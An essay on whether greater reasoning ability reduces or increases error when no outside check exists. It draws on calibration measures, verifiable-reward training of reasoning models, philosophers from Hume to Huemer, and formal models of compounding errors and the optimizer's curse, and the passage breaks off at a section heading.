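# Does greater reasoning ability reduce or increase error when nothing outside checks it?

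## What the question asks

Reasoning ability, as researchers measure it, is how well a person or a machine solves problems that have known answers. Psychologists test people on logic, numbers and patterns, and AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Much everyday and scholarly reasoning has no answer key. For example, nobody can look up the correct answer when a minister estimates what a tariff will do over twenty years or a philosopher argues about free will. Philosophers have long asked whether better reasoners get more of these conclusions right, and psychologists and AI researchers have since tested parts of this question in experiments.

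One might expect greater reasoning ability to reduce error even without an outside check. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) starts from the large body of evidence that high-capacity reasoners do better on many kinds of reasoning task. It would be odd if they lost that advantage when nothing checked their answers.

The rival expectation is that an able reasoner who has gone wrong builds a better defence of the mistake. Descartes, in *Discourse on Method*, published in 1637, thought the greatest minds "open likewise to the greatest aberrations". He expected more truth from people reasoning about their own affairs, where a bad judgement soon punishes whoever made it, than from a scholar in his study. Nothing follows from the scholar's speculations except perhaps some vanity, and the further they stray from common sense, the more ingenuity he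 needs to make them look probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* makes a modern version of the complaint. It draws on work by Taber and Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to one-sided judgement because they had more ammunition against arguments they disliked. (Knowing a lot about politics is not the same as reasoning well, so the finding bears on the question only indirectly.)

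Better reasoners err less on test questions by definition, because researchers identify them by their scores on such questions. The two expectations conflict only over whether this advantage carries over to questions without an answer key. Part of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "err less".

### Three measures of error

The plainest measure is the error rate, the share of conclusions that are false.

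Errors can also lean in one direction. Suppose two surveyors measure a field that is 100 metres long. One reports 110 metres every time. The other reports 90 and 110 by turns. Each is 10 metres out on every attempt, yet averaging the second surveyor's figures gives the right length, while averaging the first surveyor's figures changes nothing. Statisticians call the part of error that repeats in the same direction bias, and the part that changes from one attempt to the next variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the split to AI models by asking a model the same question at least 30 times or so and decomposing its error:

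error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick one wrong option, and variance is a tendency to vary among the options. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that is variance, from 0 (the model makes the same mistake every time) to 1 (its mistakes have no pattern). The first surveyor scores 0 and the second scores 1. Because the measure is a share, a model's error rate can fall while its error-incoherence rises.

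A reasoner working alone can notice errors that vary more easily than errors that repeat. Someone who does a problem five times and gets five different answers knows that something is wrong, but getting the same wrong answer each time gives no such warning and may well make them more confident. In people, repeated errors often favor a conclusion they would like to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

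The remaining measure is calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions should be correct if each has a confidence of 0.8.

One reasoner can be more accurate than another but less well calibrated. Suppose two reasoners each answer 100 questions. Reasoner A states 60% confidence every time and is right 60 times, while Reasoner B states 95% every time and is right 80 times. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A's score is 0.6 × 0.4²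 + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and B's is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825.

| | Reasoner A | Reasoner B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% | 95% |
| Errors that a trusting user expects in 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Errors that the user gets | 40 | 20 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.1825 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 | 0.15 |

B errs half as often as A and has the better Brier score, but anyone who trusts B's stated confidence will see four times as many errors as they expect. If B had stated 80% confidence, its score would have been 0.16. Overconfidence added the other 0.0225, which is the square of the 0.15 gap between B's stated confidence and its accuracy.

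Whether B is the better adviser depends on the stakes. If a right answer gains one unit and a wrong one loses one, a user gains an average of 0.6 per decision by following B and 0.2 by following A. Suppose a wrong answer loses ten instead. A's user calculates an expected loss of 3.4, declines to act and loses nothing. B's user calculates an expected gain of 0.45, acts, and loses 1.2 on average. B, the abler reasoner, does more harm in this case, entirely because its stated confidence leads the user to act.

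Real reasoners state different confidences on different questions, so researchers need a summary over all of them. The usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets it out, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

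ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A reasoner who answered half of the questions as A does and half as B does would have an ECE of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. A low ECE doesn't prove knowledge. If half of a set of statements are true, someone who assigns 50% to each has an ECE of zero but hasn't helped us tell which are true. That person's Brier score is 0.25, only slightly worse than A's.

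B's pattern occurs in practice. Guo and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. The average confidence of LeNet, an older network with 5 layers, closely matched its accuracy. ResNet, with 110 layers, was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They say they cannot claim causality, but they suggest a mechanism: once a network classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence, and a larger network can raise it further. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

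### What counts as an outside check

An external check tests a conclusion without relying on the reasoner's own judgement. The check can be an event, such as whether a forecast storm arrives, or a measurement, such as a laboratory result that confirms or refutes a diagnosis. In mathematics and logic, it can be a proof checker, a program that verifies each step against formal rules. Where none of these is available, an independent critic can look for the flaw, although a critic who shares the reasoner's assumptions will miss the errors that come from them.

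Outcomes can also be misleading. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested the hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His record looked excellent because he was infecting the patients himself.

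A check can come at two times, which discussions of unchecked reasoning often fail to distinguish. It can come when somebody uses the judgement, catching a wrong conclusion before it does damage, or earlier, while the reasoner is learning. A fire crew commander who orders everyone out of a building cannot verify the decision at that moment, but has learned from years of fires in which buildings did or did not collapse. Learning soon afterwards whether a judgement was right is called outcome feedback. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's contrast between a meteorologist, who gets prompt and accurate feedback on her forecasts, and an emergency room physician, whose feedback is absent or biased.

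Kahneman was sceptical of expert intuition and Klein admired it, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor sign that either condition holds. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He learned from the training school's statistics that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

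### Reasoning models and their answer keys

The difference between a check in training and a check in use is especially clear for current AI. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

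Where the score comes from is what matters here. Developers of chatbots had commonly taken it from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a fixed function that verifies the answer, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In symbols, the training maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

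Here x is the problem and y is the model's response. In the simplest version, the checker's score v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL term measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the trainer checks the result of an attempt and leaves the method to the model.

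The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this in nearly pure form to a model named R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, the rewards came only from rules, such as whether the answer matched, whether the code ran properly and whether the format was right. During training, the model began pausing to recheck its own steps, though it had no worked human examples to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was also hard to read and mixed languages. The company therefore put the successor, R1, through further rounds of training, one of them aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. Rechecking may well catch mistakes, but it is not an external check, because the same network that writes the answer also reviews it.

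The answer keys also have limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where automatic checking works (mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions, games) and notes that an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the comparison of final answers brittle, since a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong. Some training called RLVR has no answer key. In a variant described in *CPMobius* (2026), the trainer samples many answers from the model and treats the most common one as correct. This is a sensible way to reduce variance, but where the model is biased toward a wrong answer, the training rewards that answer.

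*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that training with verifiable rewards applies only where the output can be checked objectively, and that even there the reward captures a narrow notion of quality. Users also ask the trained model about business plans, medical worries and the meaning of a poem, which have no answer key. Scoring the final answer 1 or 0 also gives a lucky guess the same score as a solid derivation, so it does not reward the model for reporting 60% confidence when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

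### Why the subject matters

A person working alone can usually catch a wrong answer in arithmetic with a second calculation. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so a few seconds of addition exposes the error (the ball costs 5 cents). About half of the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard still gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Greater ability went with fewer errors here, but it did not guarantee that people did this quick check.

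Forecasts can be checked only once the outcome is known, and how much that check helps depends on how regular the events are. Kahneman and Klein point out that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail, though they are just as intelligent when predicting hail. Kahneman and Klein also think that forecasting political events decades away is impossible. If so, extra ability cannot make those forecasts more accurate and can only add confidence.

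Political disputes mix questions that evidence could settle with conclusions that people badly want to reach, so errors that favor one side are a more pressing worry there than in arithmetic. Philosophical claims are seldom checked, even late. Descartes admired mathematics for its certainty and observed that after centuries of work by the most distinguished minds, everything in philosophy was still disputed. At most one of several conflicting opinions can be true, so disagreement sets a minimum error rate even when there is no answer key. If four equal camps hold four incompatible views, at least three quarters of the people in them are wrong. The disagreement does not show which camp is right, or whether the ablest people are in it.

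Errors in unchecked reasoning are hard to measure because counting them requires knowing the right answers. Experiments therefore use questions that somebody could check, and withhold the answers from the person or model being tested. They can measure all three kinds of error precisely, but applying their results to philosophy or the distant future requires assuming that reasoning works the same way where no answer key exists. Experts' track records come closer to real stakes, but cover only questions that have been resolved. Formal models show which conditions would make errors accumulate or cancel, but not whether real reasoners meet those conditions. Philosophical argument can address questions that never resolve, though it yields no error rates. AI systems at work offer many realistic tasks, but their errors are recorded only when somebody finds them, and this report's question concerns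 the errors nobody finds.

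## Philosophical arguments about reasoning that judges itself

A reasoner with no outside check can still review its own work and ask how far to trust it. Philosophers have long argued about how much this review is worth, and their arguments bear on where a reasoner's trust in itself can come from and whether greater ability justifies more of it.

### The regress of doubt

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), starts with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes when applying them. Anyone who adds up a long column of figures should therefore consider how often they have been right about such sums before, and limit their confidence in the total accordingly. Hume says that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof when he first finds it. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows more when his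 friends approve it, and is complete only when scholars in general accept it.

Ability counts for something in this account. Hume thinks that a person of good sense and long experience usually has more confidence in his opinions than a foolish and ignorant one, and ought to. But even the best reasoner remembers past mistakes and must expect more of them. From here the argument runs as follows:

1. Every judgement comes from a mind that sometimes errs.
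2. Whoever makes a judgement should therefore correct it by estimating how reliable that mind is.
3. The estimate is also a judgement by the same mind, so it needs a correction too, and so does that correction, without end.
4. Each correction takes away at least a little confidence in the original conclusion.
5. Endless corrections therefore reduce that confidence to nothing.

Step 4 is the weak one, because doubting a probability doesn't lower it unless the values you consider possible, weighted by their likelihood, average less than the original figure. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.9, then begins to doubt that figure and decides that 0.85 and 0.95 are equally likely to be right. Her probability of rain is still 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.9.

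Some doubts do justify changing the forecast. Suppose the forecaster's method gives a 90% chance of rain but breaks down one time in ten, and rain is as likely as not when it does. Her probability should then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so correcting for fallibility lowers her confidence. But if she then decides that the breakdown rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the answer is still 0.86. The regress has no further effect once a new doubt tells her nothing about which way she is likely to be wrong.

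Step 5 has its own fault. Hume writes that nothing finite can survive a decrease repeated forever, but a metre of string that loses a quarter of a metre, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, never gets shorter than half a metre. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", and describes this verdict as extreme but not untypical.

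Hume didn't expect anyone to give up their beliefs. Nobody, he says, has ever sincerely and constantly held that everything is uncertain. After a correction or two the thinking becomes forced and unnatural, and it loses its influence on what people believe. This has an odd consequence for able reasoners. If strain is what protects belief, a mind that followed subtle arguments without strain would have less protection. (It might also notice what is wrong with step 4.)

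Despite these objections, a track record is still needed. The forecaster could correct her figure to 0.86 only because she had learned from watching the weather how often her method failed. A philosopher who has worked on free will for thirty years has no comparable count of her errors. She may have an excellent record on logic puzzles, but to use it here she has to assume that she is as reliable about free will as about puzzles, which the record doesn't show.

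### Epistemic circularity

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers whether the senses could make up the missing record by checking themselves. The obvious reason to trust eyesight is that it has usually been right. For example, somebody believes that there is a goldfinch outside the window, and a second person looks and sees it. Suppose that 97% of a large sample of such beliefs turn out true. Using this result to conclude that sense perception is reliable already relies on sense perception, because somebody had to look to check each belief. A camera doesn't help, since somebody has to look at the photograph.

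Alston calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are also basic. The difficulty is clear for reasoning, because an argument that reasoning is reliable is itself reasoning. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, compared this kind of defence to settling whether a man is honest by taking his word for it.

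Alston thinks the observations of goldfinches can support the conclusion that eyesight is reliable, provided that people are justified in believing what they see so long as they have no reason to doubt it, and need not first show that their eyes are reliable. The argument still won't persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses, because that person rejects its premises. Alston also writes that we can defend any particular belief as firmly as we like, but can't finish defending all our beliefs, because each defence relies on other beliefs that need defending too.

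Letting circular arguments justify their conclusions creates a problem. In his 1993 book *The Reliability of Sense Perception*, Alston imagined a fortune-teller who uses a crystal ball to check what the same crystal ball has told her, and so finds it 100% accurate. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that the problem is worse than Alston thought.

Using an outside check also takes reasoning, because somebody has to read the instrument, decide that the reading bears on the theory, and draw the inference. The argument therefore doesn't support trusting only outside checks. Reid asked why he should trust his reason more than his senses when both came "out of the same shop". In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel makes the related point that any criticism of a piece of reasoning is more reasoning, so nobody can step outside reason and judge it as a whole.

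Ernest Sosa accepts the circularity of using our faculties to judge those same faculties. He thinks that someone with a coherent picture of the world, including an account of why her faculties work, is better placed than someone without one, even though she used those faculties to build that picture. *Circularity and Stability* replies that coherence cannot provide an outside evaluation, and that people can assess their sources of belief only from within. If so, experimenters face the same circularity as armchair philosophers.

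An experimenter has an advantage over a fortune-teller who consults the same crystal ball twice, because an experiment can contradict her prediction, while the fortune-teller's second answer always agrees with the first. A physicist who predicts a reading of 40 and sees 55 learns that something is wrong, even though she relies on her own eyes and logic to learn it. Rereading one's own argument falls between these cases, since it catches slips more easily than mistaken assumptions.

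### Evidence that one's thinking is impaired

Sometimes a reasoner learns something about its own condition that bears on how well it has judged its evidence. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. Adam Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes a pilot who does tricky calculations and concludes that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement but can leave a pilot feeling clear-headed. Elga says she should become much less confident, even if the altitude has not affected her and her calculation is flawless. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the pilot knows that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

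David Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, makes the same point with a problem in pure logic. A man is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles almost always wrong, even though they feel normal. Suppose he is one of the 20% who are immune. His answer follows from the premises, and he sees that it does.

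Christensen still thinks the man should become less confident in his answer. It would not seem sensible for the man to bet heavily on it or, if it were a dose for a critically ill patient, to write the prescription without asking someone else to confirm it. He may reply that he must be immune to the drug because he can see that the answer is right. But he has watched videos of drugged people insisting on wrong answers in just this way. He therefore has to set aside, at least in part, reasons that are in fact conclusive.

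Christensen admits that something is lost when a person who reasoned perfectly ends up unsure of a simple logical truth. Philosophers also disagree about how far the man's confidence should drop. Some told Christensen that it should be no higher than 20%, others that the man should stay fully confident, and others chose something in between. Some warnings also deserve less weight than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a known practical joker who smirks while telling someone that they have swallowed a hallucinogenic drug.

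Christensen argues that even a "cognitively perfect" thinker would sometimes have to lose confidence in her own reasoning. She could receive strong but misleading evidence that someone had drugged her, and a perfect thinker doesn't ignore evidence because it happens to mislead. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, is inclined to accept that ordinary people should lose confidence in such cases, but he rejects the claim for an ideally rational person. Christensen discusses an idea from the philosopher Hartry Field that gives Schwarz's position some support: if logical truths are fully credible to an ideal thinker, evidence that she has been drugged has no bearing on how credible they are.

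No actual reasoner is ideal, so in practice the answer depends on how the impairment affects able people. Suppose one pilot gets 99% of her fuel calculations right at sea level and another gets 90% right. If hypoxia reduces both to 50%, both should be about 50% confident, which is a larger drop for the abler pilot. If pilots as able as she is still get 80% right at that altitude, she can reasonably be 80% confident, but she would need results from that altitude to know this. She can't infer it from her record at sea level or from feeling that she is thinking clearly, since hypoxia leaves that feeling intact.

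Elga also limits the duty. A scholar tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, goes to Oxford, and adopts the prevailing view there on a disputed question about language. He later learns that at Harvard he would have read the same arguments and reached the opposite view. He should lose confidence if Oxford made him too easily impressed by its professors, so that he fell short of his own standards. But if the two universities teach different standards of reasoning and their students apply them perfectly, Elga says the coin toss gives the scholar no special reason for doubt, and he may conclude that he was lucky. Otherwise no reasonable person could ever learn that chance had shaped how they judge, and people plainly can.

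Elga grants that at most one of the two universities' positions can be justified. On his view, then, the scholar should retreat when evidence about his own thinking points to lapses from his standards, but such evidence does not protect him if the standards themselves are wrong. An abler scholar would presumably lapse less often, but he would also apply a bad standard more faithfully.

### Correction by experience and discussion

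John Stuart Mill was more interested in how people get rid of their mistakes. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), he asks why sensible opinions prevail as often as they do, given that few people can judge a difficult question and that most of the eminent men of every past generation held opinions that later generations rejected. His answer is that people can correct their errors through experience and discussion. Experience alone isn't enough, because people have to argue about what it means. Mill thought that even Newton's physics deserved the confidence placed in it only because anyone was free to challenge it. (Physicists did later correct it.)

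Mill argues that high ability is no substitute for criticism from others. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who had better grounds than almost any other ruler for thinking himself the wisest man of his time, yet persecuted the Christians in the sincere belief that he was protecting society.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went further in "The Fixation of Belief" (1877). He wrote that people settle their opinions by clinging to what they already think, by letting an authority decide, by adopting whatever seems agreeable to reason, or by testing ideas against something their thinking cannot affect. He attributed the third method to metaphysicians, and said that "agreeable to reason" only means what a person is inclined to believe. Plato, for example, found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths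 of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce thought such inquiry develops much as taste does, and follows fashion.

He also suggested a cause. Natural selection would favor sound logic in practical matters, where mistakes have serious consequences, but elsewhere an animal might do better with pleasant and encouraging illusions. In an unfamiliar field, or one where experience doesn't keep checking the results, Peirce thought even a powerful intellect would often lose its way. Of all these arguments, this comes closest to a direct answer about able reasoners, but Peirce rested it on a broad appeal to history and counted no cases. It also concerns a different kind of error from Hume's slips in arithmetic. If private reasoning drifts toward what is agreeable, its errors tend in the same direction, and going over the argument again will not average them out.

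Anyone who knows the rules can check each step of a mathematical proof, and Hume observed that even an expert mathematician becomes more confident in a proof when his friends approve it. This outside checking weakens mathematics as a counterexample, even though mathematicians working alone have produced many lasting results and Mill himself made an exception for mathematics because all the argument in geometry is on one side.

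Philosophy is a harder problem for Mill. Philosophers have debated for more than two thousand years, and Descartes found everything in their subject still in dispute. Training hasn't made their judgements especially stable either. In experiments, philosophers' verdicts on moral puzzles shift with the order in which they read them. Discussion may work well only where experience can settle some of the points raised. The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber have since based a theory of reasoning on an idea close to Mill's, that people reason best when they argue with others, and parts of the theory can be tested experimentally.

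### Arguments one cannot refute

Discussion also exposes people to skilful arguments for false conclusions. In "Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?" (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three policies for a controversial question: accepting what the experts say, weighing the arguments personally, and giving up on finding the answer. Teachers of critical thinking recommend the second, but Huemer thinks it is usually the worst choice for someone who wants to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones. The experts know more than the student and have spent longer on the question. If they agree, they are more likely to be right than a student who disagrees with them. If they disagree, even the experts have failed to reach a common answer by weighing the arguments, and the student has little reason to expect to do better.

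The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reaching a similar position from experience in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013). He read Immanuel Velikovsky's books, which rewrote ancient history, and found them convincing. He then found a rebuttal just as convincing, and then the replies to it. He decided that in this field his feeling of being convinced was no evidence that an argument was true, and he went back to believing the professors. He adds that very intelligent people often decline to accept conclusions they cannot refute, such as the claim that we live in a computer simulation.

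Probability theory supports Alexander as far as his own case goes. An argument that convinces somebody should raise their odds on its conclusion by this factor:

(share of true arguments that convince them) ÷ (share of false arguments that convince them)

If the two shares are equal, the factor is 1 and the argument should not change the reader's confidence in the claim. Suppose three readers each read arguments for 100 surprising claims, of which 10 are true, and believe every claim whose argument convinces them. All three find 90% of the arguments for true claims convincing, but the novice is also convinced by 90% of the arguments for false ones, the able reader by 30% and the specialist by 5%.

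| | True claims believed (of 10) | False claims believed (of 90) | Share of believed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| Able reader | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| Specialist | 9 | 4.5 | 67% |

The novice does no better than by picking claims at random. The able reader does better but is still wrong three times out of four, because most surprising claims in this example are false. Long arguments would make things harder for all three readers, since they have more steps where something can go wrong.

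The main objection to distrusting such arguments is that someone who ignores all 100 avoids the false claims but also misses the 10 true ones. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. A layman who followed Huemer's advice and deferred to them in 1930 would have been wrong. The experts could not all have followed it either, because somebody has to accept a new argument before there is any expert agreement to defer to. The advice is also somewhat awkward because it rests on a controversial philosophical argument, which readers have to weigh themselves before they can decide to stop weighing such arguments.

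Still, the objection is strongest for people who are good at telling true arguments from false ones, and they may not know who they are. An excellent physicist may be in the novice's row when she reads ancient history. A novice's conviction feels much like a specialist's, so she cannot tell which row she is in from how convinced she feels. She would have to know how many of the arguments that once convinced her later proved false, and nobody has kept that count for unchecked questions. Philosophical argument can show that a reasoner's own endorsement is limited evidence of its reliability. But the percentages in the table are invented, and argument alone cannot supply real ones or establish whether they improve with ability.

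## Formal models of how errors build up, cancel or get selected

A small formal model can show which quantities decide whether ability helps, and how far one of them has to change before the answer reverses, but mathematics can't supply the missing percentages either. The figures in the examples below are invented unless the text names a source.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an argument has n steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and each step is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that every step is right is then pⁿ.

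| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A reasoner whose accuracy per step improves from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a tenth as many errors, and her 100-step arguments are much more likely to be free of them. If she then attempts 1,000-step arguments, the chance that one is free of errors is 0.37, the same as for her 100-step arguments before she improved. The expected number of errors, n × (1 − p), is 1 in both cases. In this model, ability reduces error unless arguments get longer at least as fast as the error rate per step falls.

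Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task an AI model can finish with a given chance of success, s:

longest task ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

This formula gives a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error when the accuracy per step is 0.99, and 693 steps when it is 0.999. They conclude, optimistically, that a gain in accuracy that looks small on a short test can make much longer tasks possible. The pessimistic reading uses the same formula and adds only the assumption that people who can do longer tasks will probably attempt them.

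The formula gives the chance that the whole argument is sound, which is lower than the chance that its conclusion is true. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and an unsound argument reaches the right one half the time, a 100-step reasoner with an accuracy of 0.99 per step is right 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 68% of the time.

The result also depends on errors at different steps being independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the limits without that assumption. The chance that an argument is sound is at most the accuracy of its least accurate step, and at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates. For 100 steps, each with accuracy 0.99, the chance could be anything from 0 to 0.99. It would be 0.99 for someone who reasons perfectly except on one day in a hundred, when she is ill and gets everything wrong.

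Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant along the chain. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, when answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting every answer right through turn 15. Accuracy fell partly because the models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes, which the researchers showed by planting errors in the record of the conversation. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer were largely unaffected. For the affected models, pⁿ calculated from the first few steps would overestimate the chance of getting every step right.

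People reread their work, so the model should also allow for correction. If a reasoner who gets each step right with probability 0.99 catches and corrects 90% of her errors, her accuracy per step rises to 0.999, and the chance that her 100-step argument is sound rises from 37% to 90%. She would get the same result without checking if she were able enough to make a tenth as many errors in the first place.

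The catch rate probably isn't the same for every error, though. A dropped minus sign may stand out on rereading, but a mistake caused by a false belief will still look right to someone who holds that belief. Suppose that 1,000 steps contain 5 slips, of which rereading catches 90%, and 5 mistakes caused by false beliefs, of which it catches none. The reasoner catches 4.5 errors out of 10, and her 100-step argument is sound with probability 0.58. An abler reasoner with the same false beliefs makes only 1 slip, but this raises the probability only to 0.60. She catches 0.9 errors out of 6, a rate of 15% compared with the first reasoner's 45%, because 5 of her 6 errors come from false beliefs. If she also made only 1 mistake from false beliefs, the probability would be 0.90.

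Aksu gives a rule for how much passing a check should change confidence in an answer, similar to the rule for how far a convincing argument should move a reader. Passing multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the share of right answers that pass, divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has odds of 1.5 to 1. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, passing it triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance. Passing a second, equally good check raises them to 13.5 to 1, or 93%.

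The rule requires that each check fail independently of the others and of whatever produced the answer. Someone who rereads an argument with the same beliefs will accept most of the same wrong steps again. The ratio for the second reading is then close to 1, so the reader gains little from it except perhaps confidence.

### Choosing the argument that looks strongest

A reasoner who judges each argument without bias can still go wrong by comparing many arguments and keeping the one that seems best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when the analyst has overestimated it.

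Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a simple example of the optimizer's curse. Three options are each worth exactly 0, and their estimates vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

The same arithmetic applies to arguments if we replace an option's value with an argument's strength. Suppose somebody considers ten equally worthless arguments, and how strong each one looks to him is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best will look 1.54 strong. If he considers 100, the best will look 2.51 strong on average, so searching harder makes him more impressed by a worthless argument. The 2.51 figure is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such draws, as given in *Calculating the expected range of normal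 samples* (2026).

An abler reasoner presumably judges arguments more accurately. If the noise in her judgments is half as large, the best of 100 arguments looks only 1.25 strong to her, so she is less misled by 100 arguments than he was by ten. She would have to consider about 600 to be misled as badly. In this example, greater ability increases error only if the number of arguments she considers grows much faster than her accuracy, because each extra argument adds less to the error than the one before.

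Discernment matters even more if the reasoner wants a particular conclusion and keeps looking until an argument for it seems good enough. If he accepts any argument that looks stronger than 2, then with noise of 1 he has a 21% chance of accepting at least one of ten worthless arguments, and a 90% chance with 100 of them. With noise of 0.5, the chance with 100 is 0.3%.

These results favor ability, but they assume that ability makes a person a better judge of arguments. It may also make her better at inventing them. Someone who can find a plausible reply to every objection may make her weak arguments look stronger, which increases the noise. If the noise rose to 2, the best of only ten worthless arguments would look about 3.1 strong. When the same person invents and judges the arguments, it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

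Worthless arguments are also the worst case. When some options really are better than others, the best one often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighboring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
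| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper put the overestimates for gaps of 1 and 2 at 0.22 and 0.05. Smith and Winkler's simulation contained an error that made these figures too low, and they thank a reader at a consulting firm for pointing it out.

In this table, choosing the option with the highest estimate is still the best policy. The mistake is to take that estimate at face value, so the curse affects calibration more than choice. It can also make the choice worse if some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest are the most likely to rank highest by luck. In philosophy, this would favor speculative arguments whose strength is hardest to judge.

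Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back toward what one would have expected beforehand, keeping this fraction of the difference:

variance of true strengths ÷ (variance of true strengths + variance of noise)

If true strengths and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, an argument that looks 2 better than average should count as 1 better. If the noise has half that standard deviation, the argument should count as 1.6 better. If all the arguments are worthless, even the most impressive should be ignored. Ben-Haim objects that this correction requires knowing the distributions. An investor can estimate them from how earlier projects turned out, but a metaphysician has no record of the true strengths of past arguments.

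### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

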